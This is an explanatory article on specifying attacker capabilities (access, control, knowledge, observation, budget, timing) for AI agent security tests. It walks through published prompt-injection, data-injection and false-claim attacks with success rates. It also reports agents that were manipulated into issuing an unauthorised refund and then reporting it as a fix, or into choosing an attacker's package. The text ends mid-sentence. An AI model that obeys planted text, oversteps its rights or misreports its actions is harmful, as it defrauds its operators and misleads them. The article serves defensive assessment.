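# Specifying adversary capabilities for AI security assessments: access, knowledge, control, observation, budget and timing

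## What an adversary specification is and what it is for

An adversary specification is a written statement of what an assumed attacker can and cannot do. It defines the attacker against whom someone claims a security result for a system. Security engineers more often use the term "threat model", which is looser and usually also covers the attacker's aims and the assets worth protecting. For AI systems, the result is often a success rate, which testers measure by attacking the system a number of times and counting how often the attack works.

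If a test report on an AI assistant gives only an attack success rate of 2%, readers can't tell whether the assistant is safe to use, because the meaning of that rate depends on what the attacker could do. If the testers played a stranger who puts one paragraph on a public web page and never finds out what the assistant did with it, 2% is a bad result, because almost anyone could do the same on a thousand pages. The same rate might be rather good if the testers had the assistant's complete instructions and spent a month revising their attack against the defence in place.

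The sentence reports a conditional probability with the conditions missing. Written out, it is

P(success | system, goal, adversary)

where the vertical bar stands for "given". The number depends on which system the testers attacked, what they counted as success, and what they allowed the attacker to do. If a report leaves the adversary out, readers fill the gap with whatever attacker they happen to have in mind, and two of them can come away with opposite views of the same figure.

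### The parts of an AI assistant

The model, which takes in text and produces text, is one part of an assistant. The operator, the organisation that runs the assistant, gives it a system policy, which consists of standing instructions and settings. The policy includes the system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation) and the permissions for each tool. Tools are programs the assistant can call, for example to send an email or query a database. The user's message contains the request. While working on the request, the system may search a collection of outside text and give the model what it finds, called retrieved documents. Many assistants also have a stored memory, which holds notes from earlier tasks that the system brings back in later ones. The model's context is all the text it receives when it produces an answer or an action.

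These parts have different owners, but they reach the model through one channel. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes one run of an agent (an assistant that can take actions) as a tuple x = (s, u, r, t, π), where s is the system policy, u the user instruction, r the retrieved content, t the tool output, and π an execution policy that lists permitted actions. "System policy" as used above covers both s and π. The application joins the trusted instructions and the untrusted material into one sequence. In an ordinary program, type systems and access checks keep instructions apart from data. In an agent, the boundary is often just a sentence in the prompt saying that some of the text is untrusted, and the model may or may not act accordingly.

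Indirect prompt injection exploits this by hiding instructions in content the system reads, not in the user's message. The attacker's text, called the payload, sits in a web page or an email until the assistant reads it while doing someone else's task.

The example from here on is an invented purchasing assistant that a company's buyers use to compare offers and place orders within a spending cap. An administrator sets its policy in a console. Every night a program indexes a list of supplier pages, and when a buyer asks a question, the assistant retrieves the five passages that match best. It also keeps memory between tasks and can send email. A supplier could try to manipulate the assistant by adding text to a product page that is addressed to the assistant rather than to human customers. If that passage is among the five best matches for a buyer's question, it enters the assistant's context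 alongside the policy and the buyer's request.

### What a success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) show how much this rate changes when one condition is varied at a time. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary user tasks with injected ones, and counted an attack as successful whenever the agent carried out the injected goal. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

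Without any defence, the injections succeeded in 58.3% of cases in a workplace chat application, in 19.0% of cases in a banking application, and never in an office application with calendar and email. No security mechanism was responsible for the zero. When the researchers followed a representative task step by step, they found that the payload had reached the model, but the model ignored it and simply gave the user the requested summary of the day's appointments. They attributed the zero to a weak model doing read-only tasks, in which the user requests no action that an injected action could accompany.

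They then switched on Progent, a defence that checks each tool call against a set of rules outside the model, and the average over the three applications fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, so they next tried to get that model to allow the malicious action, using an injection that disguised it as a routine step with prior approval. The average fell again, to 2.6%.

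So an attacker who knew about the defence apparently did worse than one who did not. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the softer wording lost more compliance from the agent than it gained from the rule-writing model. That seems plausible, but it also means that 2.6% is the rate for one particular attack. An attacker who knows about Progent can still use the older attack. Taking the better of the two for each application (3.7% in banking, 10.8% in chat, zero in the office suite) gives an average of about 4.8%. An adversary specification covers a range of possible attacks, and a test tries only a few of them. Sampling error aside, the measured rate is therefore a lower bound on what the specified attacker could achieve with the best available attack.

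A success rate also needs a baseline. Alpay and Alpay pair every adversarial case with a benign one that has the same task and policy, then subtract the benign rate from the adversarial rate. If an assistant sends 1.5% of its orders to the wrong supplier with no attacker present, an attack success rate of 2% reflects only half a percentage point of attacker influence.

Their formal definition also shows how easily a specification can include an unstated assumption about the attacker. In words, they state that the attacker can write or influence retrieved content and tool outputs but cannot edit the system prompt, the defence code or the scoring code. They do not mention there what the attacker knows. In the mathematics, however, the attacker's text is a function of the system policy, the user's instruction and the execution policy, so the attacker may choose it knowing all three. This is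 reasonable for a worst-case definition, but a supplier who edits a product page does not know what a buyer will ask days later.

### The six fields

Six fields are enough to make such assumptions explicit. The right-hand column gives example entries for one possible attacker of the purchasing assistant, a supplier who can edit only its own pages.

| Field | What the writer states | Example: a supplier |
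|---|---|---|
| Access | The interfaces and stores the attacker can reach, and whether they can read, write or invoke each | Can write its own product pages; cannot open the administrator console or the memory store |
| Control | What the attacker can change through that access, down to the field, length, format and identity | Any text on those pages, under its own company name; cannot choose which passages the assistant retrieves |
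| Knowledge | What the attacker knows before the first attempt | Knows that the buyer uses an assistant; has not seen its policy |
| Observation | What the attacker learns from the system during and after attempts | Sees the emails and orders that arrive; does not see the answers that buyers get |
| Budget | The limits on attempts, queries, planted items, money, computation, labour and risk of detection | Ten page edits in a month, by one employee |
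| Timing | When the attacker can act relative to indexing, review, use, detection and repair | Can edit at any hour, but an edit has no effect until the next nightly indexing |

Some of these capabilities are easy to confuse. Two suppliers with the same write access to a shared catalogue have different control if one can fill in a long free-text description and the other can change only a price. Knowledge is what the attacker has at the start, while observation is what they can see during the attack, so someone who starts with no knowledge of the assistant but sees every reply may soon learn a good deal about it. Budget limits how much the attacker can use the other capabilities, and it matters because the success rate for one attempt is a poor guide to the chance that at least one of a hundred succeeds.

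The fields do not include the attacker's goal or the harm. The same supplier might want the assistant to recommend the supplier's offer, or might want to learn a competitor's price from the assistant's memory. The supplier's capabilities are the same in both cases, but the success rates may differ widely. Keeping the goal separate lets an assessor test several goals while holding the attacker fixed.

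A goal also has to be an event that a tester can recognise. Alpay and Alpay plant exact strings and count a violation when the forbidden string appears in the output. This undercounts leaks, as they acknowledge, because a model can leak a secret in paraphrase, so a count of zero does not show that nothing leaked.

Harm follows when the attacker achieves the goal, but it also depends on things the attacker may have no part in. If the assistant proposes a fraudulent order and the ordering system rejects it, a test that counts proposals records a successful attack even though the company loses nothing. If the order goes through, the spending cap limits the loss from that order but does not make the manipulation less likely. A tester cannot build a test from a specification that describes the attacker as "able to cause financial loss", because it names an outcome instead of the attacker's capabilities.

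### Where the scheme comes from

Cryptographers have described attackers in this way for decades. Lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin give the standard progression from weaker to stronger attackers. In a ciphertext-only attack, the attacker has only encrypted messages. In a known-plaintext attack, they also have some messages paired with their encryptions, and in a chosen-plaintext attack, they can obtain the encryption of any message they choose. Teaching material from The Open University states the shared assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm and lacks only the key.

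A security verdict on a cipher applies to a specific level of attacker capability. The El Gamal encryption scheme is secure, in a precise technical sense, against an attacker who can choose plaintexts, but it fails trivially against one who can also have chosen ciphertexts decrypted. Cryptographers can use short labels such as "chosen-plaintext attack" partly because a cipher has few places where an attacker can interact with it. An assistant with a console, an index, a memory and a mailbox has many more, so a single label covers too little.

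Machine learning needed its own way to describe adversaries once spam filters and intrusion detectors began to learn from data that attackers could influence. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorted attacks along three axes. Influence separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory ones, which only probe the trained system. Specificity ranges from attacks on one particular input to attacks on any input that will work. The security violation is either to integrity (something hostile gets through) or to availability (so many errors that the system becomes unusable). Two values per axis give eight classes of attack. Influence is the only axis that describes the attacker's capabilities, as the other two describe the attacker's goals.

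Four years later, in *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) defined a threat model as a profile of attackers, covering their motivation and capabilities, and kept it separate from the defender's security goals. They also discussed limits that fit none of their taxonomy's axes. For instance, an attacker who wants to mis-train a spam filter must ensure that the filter retrains on the misleading messages before the real spam campaign begins. This timing constraint appears in their taxonomy only as a practical difficulty.

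Where they were unsure, they preferred to overestimate the attacker. This is common practice in security research and a sensible default, since underestimating the attacker makes a system seem safer than it is. They also saw the limit of this approach. If the attacker controls all of the training data, it is hard to see how the system could learn anything useful, so they concentrated on intermediate cases and asked how much influence an attacker needs. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues examined how the particular application limits an adversary's capabilities.

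The now familiar three headings of goal, knowledge and capability appear in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), which assumes a rational adversary and derives the best attack strategy from the three. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned them into an optimisation problem. Their classifier gives each sample x a score g(x), and it flags the sample as malicious when the score is high enough. The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰ and looks for

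x* = arg min ĝ(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

In words, the attacker searches within a distance d_max of the original sample for the version with the lowest score. The goal is the quantity to minimise in the formula. Knowledge determines whether the attacker can compute the true score g or has to train a substitute on similar data and use its estimate ĝ. Capability is the constraint on how far and in which ways the attacker may alter the sample. In a PDF file, for example, the attacker can add content but cannot feasibly remove it.

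Their list puts feedback from the classifier under knowledge, along with the training data and the trained model. This grouping matters little for a malware detector. For the purchasing assistant, it would hide the difference between a supplier who sees which orders arrive and can correct a failed attempt, and one who sees nothing and has to guess.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace this framework back to Barreno and colleagues' 2006 taxonomy and suggest plotting accuracy against attack strength. In their hypothetical example, one of two classifiers is more accurate when there is no attack but falls behind as the attacker gains freedom to alter the input. Someone who compared them only without an attack would choose the one that is less robust.

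### Two arrangements from 2026

Researchers who work on agents have kept the older headings and rearranged them. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, characterises an adversary by four dimensions:

- Position is external (no access to the system, but able to place content where it will find it), semi-trusted (a legitimate user with bad intentions), or supply-chain (able to compromise a model, tool or framework before it reaches the operator).
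- Knowledge is black-box, gray-box or white-box, from seeing only inputs and outputs up to full access to the internals.
- Goal is confidentiality, integrity or availability.
- Persistence is one-shot or sustained over many sessions.

Chu uses these four labels to sort the literature, and they work well for placing an attack among the survey's 116 papers. They are too coarse to specify a test. The supplier in the table above would be external, black-box, targeting integrity, and persistent, but so would a competitor with a thousand pages in the index and a full-time team. Position combines access with control, and budget appears only as a choice between one interaction and many. Even at the weakest grade of knowledge, the attacker can see inputs and outputs, which the supplier mostly cannot. Someone with a stolen login to the administrator console does not fit easily into any of the three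 positions, although Chu does list the operator as a separate class of actor who may be untrustworthy.

Narisetty and colleagues instead begin with the assets and then label every channel as trusted or untrusted. Their attacker controls the content of at least one untrusted channel, knows the system's design, including its defences, and is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs or revises the attack with the deployed defence in mind. The attacker cannot reach the model's weights or the enforcement layer. This limit is important because the paper is about out-of-band defences, which are checks outside the model that decide which actions may go ahead, and an attacker who could edit the rules would not need to get around them.

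They spell this out because they think disagreements about whether a defence works are often disagreements about the threat model. Their main example is a study by Nasr and colleagues of twelve published defences that operate on the model or its input. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Nasr and colleagues designed attacks against each defence and achieved success rates above 90% for most. Both sets of figures can be correct, because the early ones describe an attacker who chose the attack before the defence existed, and the later ones describe an attacker who adapted to the defence. The mistake was to read the early figures as if they covered both attackers.

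The 2.6% rate in Narisetty and colleagues' own experiment applies only to the attacker they tested. The attacker in their threat model can iterate and optimise text against the specific defence, but the test used a single hand-written template, with no optimisation, against a weak model. They acknowledge this and leave the stronger attack for later work, so the rate for the attacker they specified is unknown. They also describe their results as preliminary and not peer-reviewed, and LaunchSafe, the company behind the experiment, builds agent-security tools based on out-of-band enforcement.

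## Listing what the attacker can reach and change

The access and control fields are easiest to fill in by starting from the system. Writers who start from the attacker tend to list the attack they already have in mind and stop there. The procedure has four steps:

1. List every place from which text, data or code enters the system.
2. For each place, record separately whether the attacker can read it, write to it, invoke it or schedule it.
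3. Next to each "yes", record the identity under which the attacker does it.
4. Write down what stays outside the attacker's control.

Reading means seeing what a place contains, and writing means adding or changing something there. Invoking means making the system run something, for example by sending the assistant a request or calling one of its tools. Scheduling means deciding when something runs, such as the nightly indexing.

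People often have one of these rights without the others. Anyone can write to a company's inbox by sending an email, but that doesn't let them read the inbox. In a system that starts work whenever a message arrives, sending the message is both writing and invoking, so it needs two entries.

The assistant should treat the same request differently depending on who sends it. If a supplier puts a request on its product page, the assistant should treat it as information about a product. If the supplier types that request while logged in as a buyer, the assistant should normally carry it out. An attacker with a buyer's stolen login therefore has the buyer's rights as well as the attacker's own.

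The last step, stating what the attacker can't do, is needed because readers can't tell from an omission whether the writer ruled a capability out or overlooked it.

### An attacker who can write one description

*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) specifies its attacker almost exactly in this form. A coding agent has to add a software package to a project and chooses between two candidates from a public registry. The attacker is the publisher of one of them.

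- Read: the public catalogue, including competitors' entries.
- Write: free text in the attacker's own entry, through the ordinary publishing interface.
- Invoke and schedule: nothing.
- Identity: the attacker's own genuine account. The entry passes every integrity check that the registry performs.
- Outside the attacker's control: the competitor's entry, the structured fields of every entry (including the attacker's own), the retrieval order, the model, the prompt and the user.

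This attacker is weak, so the attack is modest. The publisher adds a false statement about the competing package, for instance that its developers have stopped maintaining it. The statement contains no instruction to the agent.

The researchers built 72 test pairs in the style of four package registries, using 24 pairs of packages at three settings each. The settings differed in how strongly the structured fields, such as the date of the last release, favoured the honest package. Of the two main agents, the one running on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the attacker's package in all 72 cases, and the one running on the open model gpt-oss-120b did so in 59. The two agents made no errors in 180 decisions on a slightly larger set of pairs without the false statement.

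They then gave the same pairs to thirteen more models. The attack succeeded in 426 of 840 decisions (50.7%), but the rate varied widely by model. GPT-5.5 never chose the attacker's package, while Mistral Nemo chose it in 63 of 72 cases (87.5%). Cost limited GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 to 24 pairs each, so their rates are less certain. However, GPT-5.5 also resisted all 72 pairs in a separate test that required the agent to call an installation tool, whereas Claude Opus 5 called it with the attacker's package 43 times.

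The attacker was the same in every test, so the differences in these rates come from the systems. Every test showed the agent both entries, so the rates apply only when the agent sees the attacker's entry.

Read access is essential to this attack, because someone who can't read the competing entries in a tool library can't make a specific false claim about one of them. Louck and colleagues compare their attacker, a package publisher, with that of ToolHijacker, an earlier attack that manipulates which tool an agent selects. ToolHijacker's attacker can optimise text against a retrieval system, which the package publisher cannot do, but can't read the other entries in the library. A single scale from weak to strong would rank ToolHijacker's attacker higher and hide this difference.

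Recording the attacker's identity doesn't limit what they can claim. When the researchers attached a valid digital signature to the attacker's package, the attack still worked on 69 of 72 pairs. In 36 replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. The signature proves only who published the package, so a statement about someone else's package can still be false. Labelling each description with its publisher's name didn't help either. Flash-Lite repeated the label and still chose the attacker's package every time.

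The fields that the attacker cannot change also affect the result. In a shopping test where gpt-oss-120b had to choose by the displayed star rating, false claims changed at most 4 of 59 decisions. In another set of shopping scenarios, the same model changed its choice in 39 of 75 usable cases after a false claim that the cheaper product had been discontinued. Those listings had no field showing whether a product was discontinued, so the agent could not check the claim. Agents can still choose the attacker's option when they have fields to check. When the researchers told Flash-Lite to decide by the release date and the field that marks a package as deprecated, it still chose the attacker's package in 45 of 72 cases, sometimes after quoting the correct dates.

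### Bounding control

"Can edit a web page" is too vague for a tester, who has to know which characters on the page the attacker may change. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Hacks Agents*, give a compact way to write this down. Their indirect attacker is a content publisher who can replace one designated stretch of a tool response, web page or file:

(g, d) ↦ (g, d[σ ← d̃])

Here g is the user's legitimate task, d is the outside content, σ is the part of d that the attacker can write, and d̃ is the attacker's text. The task g is the same on both sides, so the attacker can't change what the user asked for. The rest of d also stays the same.

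The formula fixes where the attacker can write. A usable specification also has to limit what they can put there, which takes a few more questions:

- Which field can the attacker fill in?
- How long can the text be? The limit that counts is the shortest one between the attacker and the model. If the system passes on only the first 300 characters of a description, an attacker with 5,000 characters can use only 300.
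- Which formats survive? Some systems pass on only visible text, while others keep markup, hidden text, links or attachments.
- Can the attacker change metadata, such as the author's name, the date, the category or the rating?
- Can the attacker edit or delete existing items, or only add new ones? If they can edit, does that include items belonging to other people?

The answers should come from the real system, because assumptions about metadata are easy to get wrong. Louck and colleagues put every structured field outside the attacker's control, but they also mention that a publisher sets its own version number. A real publisher could presumably also change the release date by releasing again. Their attacker is therefore slightly weaker than the real one. This is harmless when the attack succeeds anyway, but it would matter if someone cited GPT-5.5's result of zero as evidence of safety.

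### When a field boundary does not hold

Even an accurate list of writable fields can understate the attacker's control. A database keeps an email's sender and body in separate fields, and someone who writes the body can't change the sender. But when the system passes the email to a model, both fields become part of one stretch of text. The model has to infer where each field begins and ends from punctuation, which an attacker can also write in the body.

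Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, exploit this. They divide the data an agent receives into trusted data, which the tool itself generates (a sender's address, the identifier of a button), and untrusted data, which outsiders can write (the body of an email, a product review). In agent data injection, the attacker writes only in an untrusted field but imitates the structure around it, so that the model takes part of the text for trusted data. In their notation,

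LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ∥ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ∥ D_A, D_U))

where I stands for the instructions, D_T for the trusted data, D_U for the untrusted data and D_A for the attacker's text, and ∥ means that one text is embedded in another. The left side describes what actually happened: the attacker's text is inside the untrusted data. The right side describes how the model behaves, which is almost as if the attacker had written to the trusted data.

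Databases and web browsers have long had a similar problem, which programmers solve by neutralising the characters that mark a boundary. This works because ordinary programs recognise only exact syntax. The models also accepted imitations of that syntax, which an ordinary program would treat as plain text, so neutralising a few characters isn't enough.

Across six models, the technique succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of cases on data in JSON, a common structured format, and in 33.3% to 100% on web page data. When Choi and colleagues ran complete AgentDojo tasks with GPT-5.2, agent data injection succeeded in 49.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for attacks that planted instructions. GPT-5.2 had apparently been trained to ignore planted instructions, but that training doesn't help when the planted text looks like a fact the agent needs for the user's task.

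The defences had the same gap. A classifier meant to detect injections caught none of the 108 data injections. Progent, the rule-checking defence discussed earlier, reduced the attack success rate to 22.2%. Only the strict mode of CaMeL, a defence that tracks where each value came from, stopped every attack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

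The attack also worked on commercial products. On a shopping page, a planted review could make three web agents click "Buy Now" instead of a button for reading more reviews. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, resisted the attack because Atlas gives each page element a random identifier that the reviewer can't predict. Choi told The Hacker News that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had confirmed the attack, but that his team had heard of no released or planned fix.

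The control entry therefore needs to state both what the store allows the attacker to change and how the model might interpret the attacker's text. The permissions show what the attacker can change, but the model's interpretation has to be tested. Until someone has run that test, "cannot change the sender's name" is a claim about the database only. The attacker also needs to know how the system formats its data, which belongs under knowledge.

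### The attacker's rights and the agent's rights

A reviewer getting someone else's agent to click "Buy Now" is an example of the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program with its own rights, and it is confused when someone who lacks those rights gets it to use them on their behalf. An attacker without payment rights can therefore cause a payment if the agent has those rights and acts on the attacker's text.

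*Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent reconciling a shop's refunds. After the agent issued a legitimate refund, the refund tool's response included a passage that the researchers had planted, which said that an earlier refund on a different order had never reached the customer. The agent checked the order, the amount and the payee against genuine records, found that they matched, and issued another refund of $3,612.59. It then listed the refund in its report as a problem it had fixed.

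In the threat model behind this test, the attacker cannot invoke tools or send messages as the agent, and did not need to do either. The entry "the attacker cannot issue refunds" would therefore be true of the attacker's own rights but badly misleading about the risk. A better entry would be "cannot invoke the refund tool directly; the agent can invoke it, and reads text that the attacker can influence". This requires listing the agent's rights next to the attacker's.

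How much an attacker can gain from the agent's rights depends on what the system checks before it acts. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, distinguishes capability gating, which decides which tools the agent has, from per-call authorisation, which decides whether a particular call, with its amount and recipient, may go ahead. He audited the public code of the agent-building frameworks LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, and of a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three had capability gating, but none checked by default whether the values in a call were authorised.

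To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and the default code executed it against a simulated merchant system. He wrote the call himself, so the demonstration shows what happens once an attacker has misled the model, but not how often an attacker would manage that. A separate benchmark he cites gives some idea of the rate, with twelve cheaper models attempting the unauthorised action in 60.3% of cases on average and fifteen flagship models in 18.9%.

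Some designs aim to give the agent only the rights its task requires. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that aims to limit a compromised agent to the authority in a valid grant, and warns that the system cannot make up for a policy that permits too much. Such checks would stop a payment to an unknown account but would do little against the false claim about a competing package, because the user had asked the agent to choose a package and either choice was within its rights.

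### Checking the list for gaps

Entry points are easy to forget, especially those the operator thinks of as part of the system. Liu and colleagues name six injection surfaces, meaning places where an adversary can put content that the agent will read. These are useful for rechecking the list. The right-hand column applies them to the purchasing assistant.

| Surface | What the attacker influences | Where to look |
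|---|---|---|
| Skills | Working instructions that the agent loads at the start | Any buying guide that the administrator installed from an outside source |
| Tool descriptions | The text that tells the model what a tool does, but not the tool's code or input format | Descriptions that come with an outside company's tool |
| Observations | Content that a tool returns during the task | Search results and messages from the ordering system |
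| Memory | Stored notes that the agent reads during the task | Notes from earlier purchases |
| Existing external files | The content of a record or file that is already there | A supplier's current product page |
| Attacker-created files | A new file that the agent comes across | A new page on a supplier's site |

The categories overlap, since a product page that arrives through a search tool is both an external file and an observation, but that doesn't matter for finding gaps. Liu and colleagues confirmed 479 attacks on the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, with successes on every surface. They kept only attacks that worked, so the collection shows that each surface can be used for an attack but not how often such attacks would succeed. Each attack used a single surface, whereas a real attacker who can write to two could combine them.

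The six surfaces don't cover everything an attacker might reach. Liu and colleagues leave out the user's request because they trust it. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) has a shorter list but includes an adversary who controls the user's task directly. *AgentCap* adds messages from other agents. A supply-chain attacker, in Chu's sense, can reach the model itself. Someone who can write the system policy also has a different kind of authority from someone who can only add content.

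*Beyond Handcrafted Security* assumes that the adversary may have planted a false note in memory during an earlier session, but it does not test the planting itself. An assessor who borrows that setup and lists memory as writable still has to explain how the attacker would get the note there.

### The supplier's access and control

The supplier's entries depend on a few details that the description of the purchasing assistant left open. Replies to the assistant's emails go to the human buyer, and the assistant doesn't read them. If it did, the supplier would have a second place to write. The indexer visits only the pages on the administrator's list, keeps their visible text, and splits it into passages of at most 300 words. It labels each passage with a company name from the list.

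| Entry point | Read | Write | Invoke | Schedule | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own product pages | Yes | Yes | No | Its own edits only | Its own company |
| Other suppliers' pages | Yes | No | No | No | Public visitor |
| Search index | No | Only through its own pages | No | No | Its own company |
| Buyers' questions | No | No | No | No | None |
| Administrator console | No | No | No | No | None |
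| Memory | No | Not directly; the assistant may store a note about its page | No | No | The assistant |
| Email | Messages addressed to it | Can reply to the buyer | No | No | Its own company |
| Ordering system | Orders it receives | No | Not directly; the assistant can | No | The assistant |
| Skills, tool descriptions and code | No | No | No | No | None |

The memory row is the easiest to get wrong. If the assistant reads a false claim on the supplier's page and saves it as a note, the note later appears as the assistant's own record and may not show that the claim came from the supplier.

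The supplier's control over its product pages comes to this:

- Field: all visible text on the listed pages.
- Length: no limit on the page, but at most 300 words in any one passage.
- Format: plain text by the time it reaches the model. Because the supplier runs its own web server, it can show the indexer a different page from the one that human visitors see.
- Metadata: the supplier can change the title and date printed on the page, but not the company name that the indexer attaches.
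- Existing items: the supplier can edit or delete its own listed pages. A new page has no effect unless the administrator adds it to the list.

The supplier does not control the other suppliers' pages, the list of pages to index, the ranking of passages, the buyers' questions, the system policy, the model or the spending cap. Alongside these, the assessment should list the assistant's own rights, which are to place orders up to the cap, send email and write to its memory.

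The entry for the company name is still provisional. The supplier can't change the name in the index, but it can write text on its page that looks like the start of another company's passage. The assessor has to test whether the model would treat that text as a separate offer from the other company.

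## Publishing a retrieved document compared with writing system policy

Suppose someone wants the purchasing assistant to favour one supplier. The supplier could try this by editing its product pages. A policy editor, meaning anyone who can log in to the administrator console and change the system policy, could try it from inside the company.

An attack succeeds if the assistant places an order with the supplier that would otherwise have gone to a company with a better offer. Testers can check this by running the same request with and without the attacker's change. Both attackers have the same goal, so any difference in the results comes from their capabilities. The ordering system enforces the spending cap separately from the console, so neither attacker can raise it.

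### From a product page to an order

1. The supplier adds text to its page. Nobody at the buyer's company has to approve the edit.
2. The indexer copies the page that night and splits it into passages.
3. A buyer asks for offers, and the assistant retrieves one of the altered passages along with the other suppliers' offers.
4. The text changes the model's choice, either because the model obeys an instruction or because it believes a false claim.
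5. The assistant sends the order, and the ordering system accepts it.

The supplier carries out only step 1, and the rest depends on other people and programs. For a single request, the chance of success is roughly

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(choice changes | retrieved) × P(order accepted | choice changes)

A tester who pastes the passage straight into the context skips the first factor.

### From the policy to an order

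1. The policy editor logs in to the console. The specification has to state how they can do so, for example as an administrator or with a stolen password.
2. They add a sentence that names the supplier as the company's preferred source.
3. The console saves the change, and every buyer's next task starts with the new policy.
4. A buyer asks for offers. The model reads the added sentence whatever the question is.
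5. The model applies the preference, and the assistant sends the order.

A preferred supplier is an ordinary business rule, so the policy editor doesn't need to trick the model. They may not need the model to follow an instruction at all. The administrator's list determines which pages the indexer visits, so someone who can edit that list can remove competing suppliers and leave the assistant with one offer to recommend. An assessor who thinks of the policy only as prompt text would miss this route.

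### How models rank instructions by source

Model developers train their models to give instructions different weight depending on where they come from. Researchers call this an instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, has the following order:

1. Root: fixed rules that no message can override.
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set.
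3. Developer: instructions from whoever builds an application on the model.
4. User: instructions from the person using it.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context can override.
6. No authority: tool outputs, the assistant's own earlier messages, and quoted or otherwise untrusted text.

OpenAI put root above system in September 2025, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the order in later updates, the latest from August 2026.

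Despite its name, an operator's system prompt would normally be a developer message in this scheme, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. The policy editor's instructions therefore have developer authority, so they override the buyer's instructions but not OpenAI's root and system rules. Those rules would do little to stop a policy that favours one supplier. In one of OpenAI's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention other stores, and the correct behaviour is to comply.

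The supplier's page arrives as tool output, so it has no authority, and the model should treat any instruction on it as information about the page. But authority depends on the type of message that carries the text, and the application chooses that type. If a programmer pastes product pages into a developer message without marking them as outside text, the supplier's words may reach the model with developer authority. OpenAI strongly advises developers to put such text in marked blocks, because it can otherwise be extremely difficult for a model to distinguish hostile instructions from the developer's own. The access list should therefore also record which type of message carries the attacker's text.

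Text can also gain authority by delegation. OpenAI gives the example of an employee who asks an assistant to follow the security instructions on an internal wiki page, which an attacker has altered. The employee has delegated authority to the page, so the assistant can't just ignore it. It should notice the instruction to turn off two-factor authentication and check with the employee first. Users can also delegate implicitly, for example when they ask a coding assistant to work on a project that contains a file of instructions for such assistants. If the purchasing assistant's policy included the line "follow the buying guide on the intranet", anyone who could edit the guide would have much of the policy editor's power.

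Models don't always follow the ranking. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of the instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, in which existing attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means that every attack works. Newer models seem to do much better. In different tests by Choi and colleagues, GPT-5.2 almost never followed planted instructions.

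Following the ranking doesn't protect a model from false data, which fooled GPT-5.2 far more often in the same experiments. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the ranking as a way to settle conflicts between instructions. A false statement that a competitor has stopped delivering is not an instruction and need not conflict with the policy, so the model can follow the ranking and still order from the wrong company.

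### The two attackers side by side

| | Supplier who can edit a page | Policy editor |
|---|---|---|
| Rights needed | Edit its own listed page | Log in to the console and change the policy |
| Authority that training gives the text | None | Developer level, above the buyer |
| Retrieval needed | Yes | No |
| Users affected | Buyers whose questions bring up the passage | All buyers |
| Persistence | Until the indexer replaces the passage or the administrator removes the page | Until someone restores the earlier policy |
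| Traces left | The indexed copy; retrieval logs, if the company keeps them | The policy text; the console's change log, if the editor can't alter it |
| Defences that apply | Filters and labels for outside text, checks on tool calls, comparison of orders with offers | Approval by a second person, alerts on changes, narrow console rights, comparison of orders with offers |
| What a successful test would prove | An outsider with a listed page can redirect an order | Someone with console rights can redirect orders, and the controls on the console did not prevent it |

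An investigator who opens the supplier's public page may find nothing wrong, because the indexer may have received a different version. The indexed copy is better evidence, but the next nightly indexing may overwrite it.

The policy editor's success in a test is unsurprising, because the assistant has followed its policy. A more informative test would measure whether the console accepts the change without a second person's approval, and how many orders go to the supplier before anyone notices. Neither measurement applies to the supplier, who can't open the console.

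### Why separating instructions from data doesn't stop the policy editor

Many defences against prompt injection rely on separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. Narisetty and colleagues label the system prompt as high-integrity and retrieved documents as untrusted. In the defences they favour, untrusted text can't authorise an important action. But any sentence the policy editor saves in the console gets the high-integrity label, so the defence treats it as trusted, as designed.

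The mathematics of Alpay and Alpay makes the gap easy to see. They call an agent secure, up to a small allowance ε, if

|P(Bad | s, u, O, π) − P(Bad | s, u, O₀, π)| ≤ ε

Here Bad is a forbidden outcome, and s, u and π are still the system policy, the user's instruction and the permitted actions. O is content the attacker has chosen, and O₀ is harmless content that reveals no more than O about what the agent may legitimately use. The formula compares the agent's behaviour with and without the attacker's content while everything else stays the same.

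If the policy editor replaces s with a version that favours the supplier, the new version appears in both terms. If the assistant then sends 90% of its orders to the supplier whether or not a hostile page is present, the difference is zero and the assistant passes. Editing π could also hide the attack, because the definition of a forbidden outcome depends on π, and an action the editor has added to the permitted list no longer counts as forbidden.

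The definition covers only attackers who cannot edit the system prompt. That scope is not a mistake, but it means a low ε does not show that nobody can turn the assistant towards one supplier.

Alpay and Alpay also give a formula that helps in choosing defences against the supplier:

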